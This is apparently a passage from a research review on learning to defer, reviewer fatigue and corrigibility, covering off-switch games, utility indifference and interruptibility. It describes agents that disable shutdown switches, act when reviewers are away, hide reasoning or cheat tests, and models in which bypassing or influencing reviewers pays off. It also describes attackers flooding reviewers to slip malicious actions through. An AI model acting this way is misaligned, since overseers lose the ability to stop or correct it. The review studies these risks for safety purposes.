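Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. But experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other respects, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

Another possible explanation for the losses is that participants rarely had a chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that participants in most experiments received no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Teamwork was somewhat better in the experiments that provided it. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also received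 this feedback, and with losses when they did not. A reviewer who never finds out which approved commands caused harm also lacks this feedback.

### When the system chooses the cases

How well people and an AI perform together may depend on who divides the work. In an experiment by Gupta and coauthors, either a person or an AI could classify each item. Teams beat the AI alone only when the AI chose which items to hand to people. When people chose what to hand to the AI, they tried to follow the strategy they had been given, but they were poor judges of what they knew and didn't know. Intervention records consist largely of people's choices about when to take over, so they may contain the same kind of misjudgement.

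Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a system called CoDoC that makes this choice for medical images. It works with an existing diagnostic AI without needing to change it. The AI gives each image a score for how likely disease is. CoDoC learns from past cases that include this score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the clinicians or the AI would do better, and it sends the clinicians the images on which it expects them to do better. It also smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores, which helps when there are few past cases.

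The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two clinicians read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares this practice with the AI alone and with two settings of CoDoC.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI | 64.9% | 93.9% |
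| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the setting for fewer false alarms, CoDoC would have reduced the clinicians' work from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7. It also passed more images of women over 70, for whom the AI was less reliable, to the clinicians, although it had no information about age.

A second test used chest X-rays from almost 24,000 people in Bangladesh and five commercial AI systems that look for signs of tuberculosis. CoDoC improved on three of the systems, reducing false alarms by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. To find out whether a better rule could have helped the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues tuned a very flexible rule directly on the test cases, which should have made it look better than it was. Even this rule gained almost nothing. A deferral rule can help only if people and the model each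 do better on different cases. Here, the radiologists were much less accurate than the two systems, and the scores did not reveal any group of cases where the radiologists did better.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC by combining the AI's scores with readings that clinicians had already made in their normal work, so no clinician worked with CoDoC during the tests. The results therefore depend on an assumption, common in learning to defer, that people judge a case equally well however it reaches them.

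Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested deferral with 196 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The model passed a photograph to a person when it predicted that the person would be more confident than it was. Two groups received these photographs, but only one knew that a model had chosen them. A third group received photographs chosen at random. Both groups with chosen photographs were more accurate and more satisfied than the third, and knowing about the model made no difference. The people and model together did better than either alone.

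This is good evidence that complementarity can occur with real people. It does not show that deferral made anyone better at judging a given photograph, because the groups saw different photographs, and the model had deferred those that suited people. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to participants' greater confidence in their own ability, but easier photographs could have raised both confidence and accuracy.

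### What the person sees

Telling people that the model has deferred can change how they decide. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied this using the task of judging whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Their model deferred to people on about 1% of photographs, which would cut the human work from roughly 302 hours a month to 3.

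In the experiment, 198 people each saw 80 of the deferred photographs. For a quarter of the photographs, they saw only a notice that the model had deferred. For the rest, they saw only the model's prediction, both messages, or neither. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder, but they did not test this.

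Showing participants the model's prediction reduced their accuracy. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. At those rates, a prediction helps only if the model is right at least 63% of the time. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept but only 57.7% of those it passed to people. An agent that asks for help may therefore do better by presenting the evidence without its own guess, at least until the person has formed an opinion.

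A deferral notice was less helpful in a more complicated medical task. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians to treat hypothetical patients with severe breathing problems, based on real cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI made a separate prediction for each condition. All the clinicians first worked without AI. Then some saw every prediction, while others saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table gives results for the conditions with misleading or withheld predictions.

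| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Failed to give a needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Gave an unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient did not have pneumonia, especially when the screen still showed a prediction for heart failure. They had all confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. The problem occurred mostly among the 181 clinicians who had not used such tools before, though the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

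The model had only one question to answer about each Serengeti photograph, which could explain why the notice did no harm there. A coding agent is closer to the medical case. If it flags one command in a plan of ten for review, the reviewer may assume that its confidence in the other nine is justified.

### When one kind of case dominates

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods. One defers when the classifier's confidence is low, another compares that confidence with an estimate of human error, and the third is Mozannar and colleagues' method with realizable consistency. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of those from the rarer class.

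Pesenti and colleagues then made one class artificially rare in the training data of three other datasets. As the class became rarer, it made up a larger share of the deferred cases. In the tweet dataset, that share rose from about half to about 90%.

A model can be right to pass more cases of a rare class to a person. Models are often bad at recognising a class they have seen few examples of, and the optimal rule then favours a person who is better at it. But the rule assumes that the person stays just as accurate when the rare class becomes the common one among the cases they receive.

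Pesenti and colleagues tested that assumption by asking people to sort 150 photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Their analysis included 226 participants in three groups, which saw different mixes of the same photographs. The figures marked "about" in the table are derived from the others.

| Smooth galaxies in the mix | Right on smooth | Right on non-smooth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
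| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class dominated and better on the one that had become rare. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the drop on the dominant class was statistically significant.

Two known psychological effects could be at work, and they predict opposite results. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss things that seldom appear. Airport screeners miss more weapons when weapons are rare, and mammogram readers miss more cancers when cancers are rare. This effect would have made participants worse on the rare class. The *test-taker's effect* is the tendency to expect a balanced set of answers. A student who has answered "B" five times in a row starts to doubt the sixth "B", even if it is right. This effect would have made participants worse on the common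 class, which is what happened.

How often participants gave each answer supports the same explanation. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, participants answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. They would have answered "smooth" about 67% of the time if they had judged each photograph as accurately as the group that saw an even mix. They seem to have shifted their answers towards an even split.

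Pesenti and colleagues also found that when participants in the uneven groups switched from one answer to the other, they were correct less often if the switch followed a long run of identical answers. This evidence is weaker because long runs in these groups would mostly consist of the common answer. A switch would therefore usually be to the rare answer, which is less likely to be correct whatever the person's reasons.

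Participants did not know that the mix of cases was uneven and never learned whether they were right. A reviewer who has approved thousands of harmless commands has different expectations and may be more prone to the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. That could stop them from expecting an even split, but it might also make them quicker to dismiss the rare case.

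### How deferral changes the next record

A deferral rule influences the next model's training data because it determines which cases a reviewer sees. The mix of cases affects how well the reviewer judges them, and the next model learns from the log of those judgements.

The galaxy results illustrate this loop. Suppose a model is right on 67% of smooth galaxies, and the developer knows all the true answers. In records from an even mix, the reviewer is right on 72% of them, so the model learns to pass smooth galaxies to the reviewer. They soon make up 90% of the reviewer's cases, and the reviewer's accuracy on them falls to 62%. A model trained on the new records will classify smooth galaxies itself. From then on, the log contains no human answers about smooth galaxies, so the developer cannot tell from it that the reviewer would do better with an even mix.

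The reviewer now labels 38% of the smooth galaxies as non-smooth. If the developer treats these labels as the truth and trains a model on them, the model becomes less certain about smooth galaxies and may instead pass even more of them to the reviewer.

An agent can also create this feedback loop by changing what its user pays attention to. Suppose an agent asks its user about database commands but not about emails. The user stops reading the emails, so the intervention rate on emails falls from 10% to 2%. The next intervention predictor then rates emails as safer than before, although only the user's attention has changed, and the agent becomes even less likely to ask about them.

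A developer can weaken the loop by sending reviewers a small random sample of cases regardless of what the model recommends. This sample shows how well people judge cases the model would normally decide itself, and it makes the mix of cases they review more even. The log should also record which version of the rule was running and what the reviewer saw, because people may answer differently after seeing a deferral notice. None of the experiments above retrained a model on its participants' answers, so the loop's strength in practice is unknown.

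### Limited attention

A reviewer can examine only so many cases. In the earlier example of the 100 skin patients, the doctor was 20 percentage points more accurate than the model for lesions on scarred skin, and 2 points more accurate for pigmented lesions. If the doctor has time for only 30 patients, all 30 should be patients with scarred skin. With no limit on the doctor's time, the system would make the same choice if each question counted as between 0.02 and 0.20 of an error. A limit on capacity therefore has the same effect as a penalty for asking, and the penalty rises as the reviewer's time becomes scarcer.

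The DeCCaF method assigns cases under such limits and allows for some errors being more serious than others, but it assumes that each expert's error rate is constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang and Rosewarne, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, FALCON, tracks how many cases a person has handled and models their accuracy with a fatigue curve based on psychological research. It uses reinforcement learning to learn when to ask, within an overall limit on human help. Such a system can avoid asking about a borderline case in the morning to keep the person fresh for a harder one in the afternoon.

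FALCON outperformed methods that assume constant human accuracy, and it worked for experts with fatigue patterns that were not in its training. But the benchmark specifies how quickly accuracy falls, so these results do not show that real reviewers tire in the same way.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to coding agents. A language model gives each of 125 proposed actions a risk score, and the system escalates those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer catches every danger in the first *C* reviews and then becomes less reliable. After ℓ reviews, the probability of catching a danger is

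max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions after 50 reviews and a fifth from the 65th review onwards. The table shows how many dangerous actions got through at the best escalation rate and when the system escalated everything.

| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Best share to escalate | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed if everything is escalated |
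|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was less safe than escalating only some, because harmless actions used up the attention that the reviewer needed for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this. In another simulation with *C* at 25, Turan hid one malicious action among 50 routine ones. The malicious action got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the system escalated 88% of routine actions, but never when it escalated 26%.

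No people took part in these simulations, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The best escalation rates are also specific to the dataset, in which 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous. In an ordinary log, where dangerous actions are rare, the best rates would probably be much lower.

Even fresh reviewers can miss a lot. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands even early in a session, so keeping them fresh would not have made them reliable. Accuracy also does not always fall with practice. In the galaxy experiment, it stayed about the same over all 150 photographs. A developer who wants to use a fatigue curve should therefore measure it on the actual task.

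### Loss of skill

Fatigue passes after a rest, but people can also lose skill if a model does most of the work for months. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) cites studies of writing, programming and mathematics in which AI improved people's immediate performance. Some of these studies also found that people remembered less, or did worse on a later test without the AI.

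Huang and Vishnoi model how such losses could build up. A person has a skill level *θ* between 0 and 1 and leaves a share *p* of tasks to an AI with skill *θ*ₐ. Skill and reliance change over time according to

d*θ*/d*t* = *θ*(1 − *θ*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*],

d*p*/d*t* = *κp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θ*ₐ)²].

In the first equation, the person learns from the tasks they do and forgets when they leave tasks to the AI. Δ sets how quickly they forget. In the second, the person relies more on the AI when it performs better than they do, and less when it performs worse. The constant *κ* sets how quickly they adjust.

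If the share of tasks a person leaves to the AI, *p*, is fixed, their skill settles at (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*). With Δ at 2, someone who leaves a fifth of tasks to the AI ends up with a skill of 0.67, and someone who leaves half ends up at 0.33. If reliance can change, the only stable outcomes are that the person reaches full skill and stops using the AI, or loses all skill and uses it for everything.

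A small difference in how much a person relies on the AI at the start can decide whether they gain or lose skill. Suppose the person and the AI both have a skill of 0.5. Learning and forgetting balance when the person leaves exactly a third of tasks to the AI. If they start at 30%, they gain skill, overtake the AI and rely on it less, but if they start at 35%, they lose skill, fall behind and rely on it more. For a person with the same initial skill and reliance, a better AI makes losing skill more likely.

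The extremes come partly from the model's assumptions that unused skill eventually disappears and that people can see whether they or the AI did better. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe possible patterns and did not fit it to data about people.

A system trained to defer could produce a similar spiral even if the reviewer never chooses to rely on it. As the reviewer gets less practice, their accuracy falls, and a system retrained on their recent decisions defers to them less often. CoDoC would have removed two thirds of the readings in British breast screening. If clinicians need that volume of work to stay skilled, their past readings would overestimate their accuracy on the cases it still sends them. The random sample that helps developers measure a reviewer's accuracy would also give the reviewer some routine practice, but a sample large enough to preserve skill might take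 much of the time that deferral was meant to save.

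## Why an agent would let itself be overruled

A system trained to defer will pass fewer cases to a reviewer who has lost skill. This makes sense when the question is who should read a mammogram. But if the system also stopped obeying that reviewer's order to shut down, nobody could correct it when its own judgement failed. Obeying such an order is part of *corrigibility*. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four requirements for a corrigible agent:

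- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts by the people responsible to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

An agent could accept an override because the person is probably right, or because the person has the authority to decide. Suppose a user orders an agent to delete the only draft of a report, and the agent estimates a 95% chance that the user will regret it. An agent that defers only to people who are probably right will keep the draft, while one that defers to authority will warn the user and then delete it.

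The formulas for escalation and for learning to defer use only the first reason. When reviewers are right, both reasons lead to the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from a record of good interventions which one a model has learned. They lead to different behaviour only when the agent estimates that the reviewer is wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out to what extent the first reason holds. In the game, a robot tries to maximise value for a person, but only the person knows the value *U* of the action it is considering. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

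Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8, or 2.8. A perfect reviewer allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting for review has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot gains 3.2 by leaving its off switch alone, which is the expected harm that the reviewer prevents.

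In general, if π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The last term is the value of the robot's best alternative, either acting at once or switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the person's decision works like free information, which cannot hurt someone who uses it well.

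The robot has no similar reason to accept a shutdown that is unrelated to the value of its action. If lightning switched it off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.4 in the example. The robot also has no reason to wait if it is certain that the action is worth 10, because it can only lose by waiting for a person who might stop it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

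Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies reduces the value it produces for the person, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler could not tell whether the car was driving badly.

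Adult reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer in the numerical example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 8 × *e* = 6 − 9.2*e*.

This falls below 2.8, the value of acting at once, when *e* passes about 0.35.

A reviewer of a coding agent is more likely to err by allowing a bad action than by stopping a good one. Suppose a reviewer allows 97% of good actions, the rate at which users approve Claude Code's permission prompts, and stops 13.6% of bad ones, the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.97 − 0.4 × 8 × 0.864, or about 3.06. Its advantage over acting at once shrinks from 3.2 to 0.26, so the robot should act alone if asking reduces the payoff by more than 0.26.

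Even if asking takes no time or effort, the robot does better without this reviewer once it is more than about 78% sure that the action is good. If 98% of its actions are good, waiting is better only when a bad action's harm is at least about 11 times a good action's benefit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error in a more favourable way. Their *noisily rational* person allows an action with probability

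π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*U*/β)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more errors. This person errs mostly when little is at stake. If β is 4, they allow an action worth −1 about 44% of the time but an action worth −8 only 12% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · P(correction).

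Here π′ is how steeply approval rises with the value of the action, and a correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from waiting when it is uncertain and the reviewer's approval depends strongly on the value of the action.

Anthropic's testers do not fit this model well, because they approved most of the planted commands even though the danger was meant to be obvious. If a reviewer clicks "approve" without reading, π′ is close to zero. An occasional refusal from such a reviewer gives the robot little more information than a shutdown caused by lightning would.

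An agent can learn from the record that its reviewer is too unreliable to wait for. Suppose the agent initially assumes that the reviewer errs 10% of the time. Waiting is then worth 5.08. After training on a record that an auditor has checked, the agent correctly estimates the error rate at 40%. Waiting is now worth only 2.32, so the agent does better by bypassing the reviewer. Without the audit, it might have treated every reviewer decision as correct and continued to wait. Audits that help an agent judge when to ask can therefore also weaken its reason to accept an override.

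The problem arises because the off-switch game combines asking for review with allowing shutdown. An agent with an inattentive reviewer may be right to ask less often, but it should not disable the off switch for that reason. A developer can base how often the agent asks on an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy and still require the agent to stop whenever someone tells it to. That requirement rests on the person's authority to stop the agent, which the off-switch game does not establish.

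### How obedience falls as a robot learns

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, infers from them what the person values, and takes the action that seems best, whether or not it matches the latest order. The paper defines *obedience* as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it earns over a robot that follows every order.

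"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of the person can do better by sometimes disobeying, unless the person always gives the best possible order. For example, a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

In their simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, each described by ten features the person might care about. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only orders that were already the best choice. The robot's eventual advantage was larger when the person erred more often, although it took longer to learn from less reliable orders.

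These gains depend on the robot's model including everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues left out some features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a coding agent whose model of its user covers speed and correctness but not privacy might treat an order to avoid a fast cloud service as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still eventually reached the full advantage.

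Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can account for them. If the model cannot, the robot keeps obeying. This improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it was complete. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

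### Errors that uncertainty does not cover

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a faulty model can pass this check. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot learns a person's values while working with them.) Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad action as the same. The person always orders the good one, so the robot predicts every order correctly and passes. It then starts acting alone and always takes the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders forever.

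Carey's main example is a sign error in the robot's formula for what the person values. An unknown number θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, which is either 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. In 10% of cases, a programming error gives the robot the formula 2 + 52θ instead, so it expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54.

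The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as the off-switch game paper recommends, but this does not help because shutting down is not the best choice under its formula for either value of θ. The robot therefore learns nothing from a shutdown order and can explain it only as one of the person's rare slips. It goes ahead, and in 5% of all cases the person loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which the other cases cannot offset because none is worth more than 2.

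Carey then varied the design. The table shows the best average result that the person can achieve with each version.

| Design | Best average result |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Below 0 |
| A shutdown order always works | 0.9 |
| The order always works, but the robot can avoid situations where a person could give it | Below 0 |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |

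In the second version, the person first orders the safe action. A working robot obeys and earns a reward of 1. A faulty robot heads for the risky action, but the person can still shut it down. In the last version, the large reward makes working robots shut down too, so they achieve nothing.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether the way these robots treat shutdown orders is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey argues. The case for a feature applies most naturally to everyday instructions, since a robot that improves on a clumsy one can be useful. Carey's objection fits off switches better. They are for cases where other safeguards have failed, possibly including the robot's model of the person, so they should not depend on that model. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, in a robot that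 has no incentive to remove it.

In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt prove that a robot that learns a person's values will shut down on request under conditions that include the person never requesting an unneeded shutdown and the robot knowing everything the person has observed. Ordinary coding sessions often violate both conditions, because users stop an agent when they have changed their minds, and they know about backups and colleagues that the agent doesn't know about.

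### When interventions count against the agent

If training penalises an agent for interventions, as the robot-training method RLIF does, the agent gains from anything that makes an intervention less likely. That includes behaving well, but also describing its actions misleadingly, acting when nobody is looking, or acting too quickly for anyone to stop it.

Suppose a harmful shortcut earns 5 points and an intervention subtracts 10. If the reviewer would intervene 60% of the time, the shortcut's expected score is 5 − 6, or −1. If the agent waits until the reviewer is away and the probability falls to 6%, the expected score rises to 4.4. The agent does not need a concept of a reviewer to learn to wait, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour leads to fewer penalties.

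An agent can also avoid interventions by avoiding its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) compares two algorithms on a simulated landing task. RLIF avoided interventions by staying away from the ground, while RIFT avoided them by learning to land.

A developer could add penalties for deception and for blocking the off switch. Soares and colleagues argue that the agent would then have an incentive to find ways of influencing people that the developer's definition of deception does not cover. They compare this approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They want an agent that has no incentive to resist.

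Rewarding the agent for shutting down does not solve the problem either, because the right reward is hard to find. Soares and colleagues prove that too small a reward can give the agent a reason to prevent a shutdown, and that too large a reward can give it a reason to cause one. In an invented example, the agent gets 10 points if nobody presses its shutdown button, and the chance of a press is 50%. It can give up 1 of those points to change that chance to 10% or 90%.

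| Payment for shutting down | Leave the chance at 50% | Lower it to 10% | Raise it to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row. With the highest reward, it might even deliberately cause harm so that someone presses the button.

### Making the agent indifferent

In the middle row, the agent expects the same reward whether or not someone presses the button. *Utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, adjusts the payment to keep it that way. If *U_N* is the agent's normal goal and *U_S* rewards a proper shutdown, the version in Soares and colleagues adds the following amount to *U_S* after the agent takes action *a*:

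*f*(*a*) = E[*U_N* | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U_S* | pressed, *a*].

The agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not give up anything to make a press more or less likely. But until the button is pressed, it acts exactly as if a press were impossible, which causes two problems.

The agent has no reason to keep the shutdown button useful. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will leave out the emergency stop to save even a trivial amount of effort. The agent can also gain by arranging to be shut down whenever things go badly. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected reward from just watching the coin is 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button only on tails, it still earns 10 on heads. On tails, it receives compensation equal to the expected reward given that the button isn't pressed, which is also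 10. Building the arm therefore raises its expected reward from 5 to 10.

Soares and colleagues found no way to combine the two goals that met all their requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet them in every environment of a broad class if the agent only maximises the sum of that reward over time. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety first, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for resisting a shutdown. This formalises deference based on authority, because the priority does not depend on whether the person is right.

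### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Interruptions can change what an agent learns even when nobody means them as a penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

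Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* both estimate how much reward will follow from each action, by adding the immediate reward to an estimate for the next step. Q-learning uses the best action available at the next step:

*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes:

*r* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is the action there, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If a person forces the robot to stop, the forced stop enters Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's.

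In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, one option earns 1 per step and another earns 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.5, their long-run values are 2 and 1.8. If people interrupt the first option at least half the time, its value falls below 1.8, and an agent that counts the interruptions switches to the second. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still learns the best behaviour for an uninterrupted world, and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa needs only a small change to do so, which is to base its estimate on the action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the one the person forced.

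The proofs require that the robot can try every action in every situation repeatedly, so the interruptions must not always stop it from exploring. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether *policy search*, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, could have the same property. Language model developers commonly use this kind of reinforcement learning.

Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias, so it is not a safe substitute.

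Ignoring interruptions removes the agent's incentive to resist them, but it also keeps the agent from learning from them. The robot will keep going out in the rain, and a person will have to fetch it each time. A developer who trains an agent on intervention records wants it to learn from interventions, so they can use this solution for only part of its training. For example, they could train a separate intervention predictor on the records and keep interventions out of the task reward.

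*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows another drawback, using an example in which drinking whisky interferes with an agent's later actions. Algorithms that ignore such interference leave the off switch alone, as they should, but wrongly drink the whisky, while those that take it into account avoid the whisky but disable the switch. Neither kind distinguishes a person's intervention from damage to the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the approach to changes to the agent's goal. Its agent plans as if it will control all its future actions, so it has no reason to avoid a user who might give it a different goal.

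### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, combines indifference with a small preference for accepting correction. The method starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse any update, including a shutdown. The agent then has no reason to do anything costly to prevent updates, such as deceiving people or disabling a signal. Next, the method estimates how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates. The agent receives this estimate as its reward, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts updates:

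reward = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + δ · 1{accept}.

In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. It could first detour to press a button that disables such requests. The table adds invented values to this example, including a bonus of 0.1.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
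| Go straight, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The original goal favours refusing, and the transformed goal favours going straight and accepting a shutdown. The agent receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action, and it is *myopic*, meaning it gives no weight to later rewards. It therefore has no future reward to protect by staying switched on.

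Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not include keeping that same goal. Until someone sends an update, the agent performs the task as well as it would have with the original goal. The proof assumes that the rest of the world reacts to the agent's actions and not to its goal. A further version gives the agent a reason to make any new agents corrigible, but it requires a list of the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

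Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating in their reasoning. When told they could disable the monitor, models pursuing the original goal did so 73.4% of the time. The transformed goal reduced this to 1.0%, and reduced attempts to hide their reasoning from about 17% to 0.1%.

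The models still cheated about 92% of the time, which is consistent with the method because it is meant to let people correct a bad goal and does not itself improve the goal. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the experiment shows that models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but not that training would give them one.

The reward for accepting an update does not depend on the reviewer's accuracy, so learning how often its reviewer errs does not weaken an agent's reason to accept a shutdown. This is a major advantage over the off-switch game. But the method does not teach the agent when to ask for help, and it covers only updates that arrive through channels the developer has designated. Hudson also warns that an agent may do serious damage before anyone sends an update, and that whoever controls the channels could change the agent's goal for their own purposes.

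### An override as a cost to a fixed goal

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, asks what happens if an agent sees no benefit in being corrected. Clark calls an agent *settled* if it expects interventions neither to reveal anything useful about its goal nor to catch its mistakes. For such an agent, the possibility of an intervention is purely a cost. If people intervene with probability *v* and an intervention costs the agent *L* on average, the expected loss is

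*d* = *v* · *L*.

The agent can accept this loss. It can also make itself indispensable, influence the people who might intervene, or remove their power to do so. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *q* and then recovers an amount *R* of the loss. The attempt costs *c*, and with probability *p* it provokes an intervention that costs *d*′. Its net value, compared with accepting the loss, is

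*qR* − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*).

Suppose *v* is 10% and *L* is 50, so the expected loss is 5. Trying to influence reviewers loses the agent 0.5, and half the time it succeeds and recovers 4. If the attempt provokes an intervention, the agent loses 60 rather than the expected 5, a difference of 55. If this happens 5% of the time, the attempt's net value is 2 − 0.5 − 2.75, or −1.25, and the agent should leave the reviewers alone. If it happens 1% of the time, the net value is 0.95, and the attempt is worthwhile.

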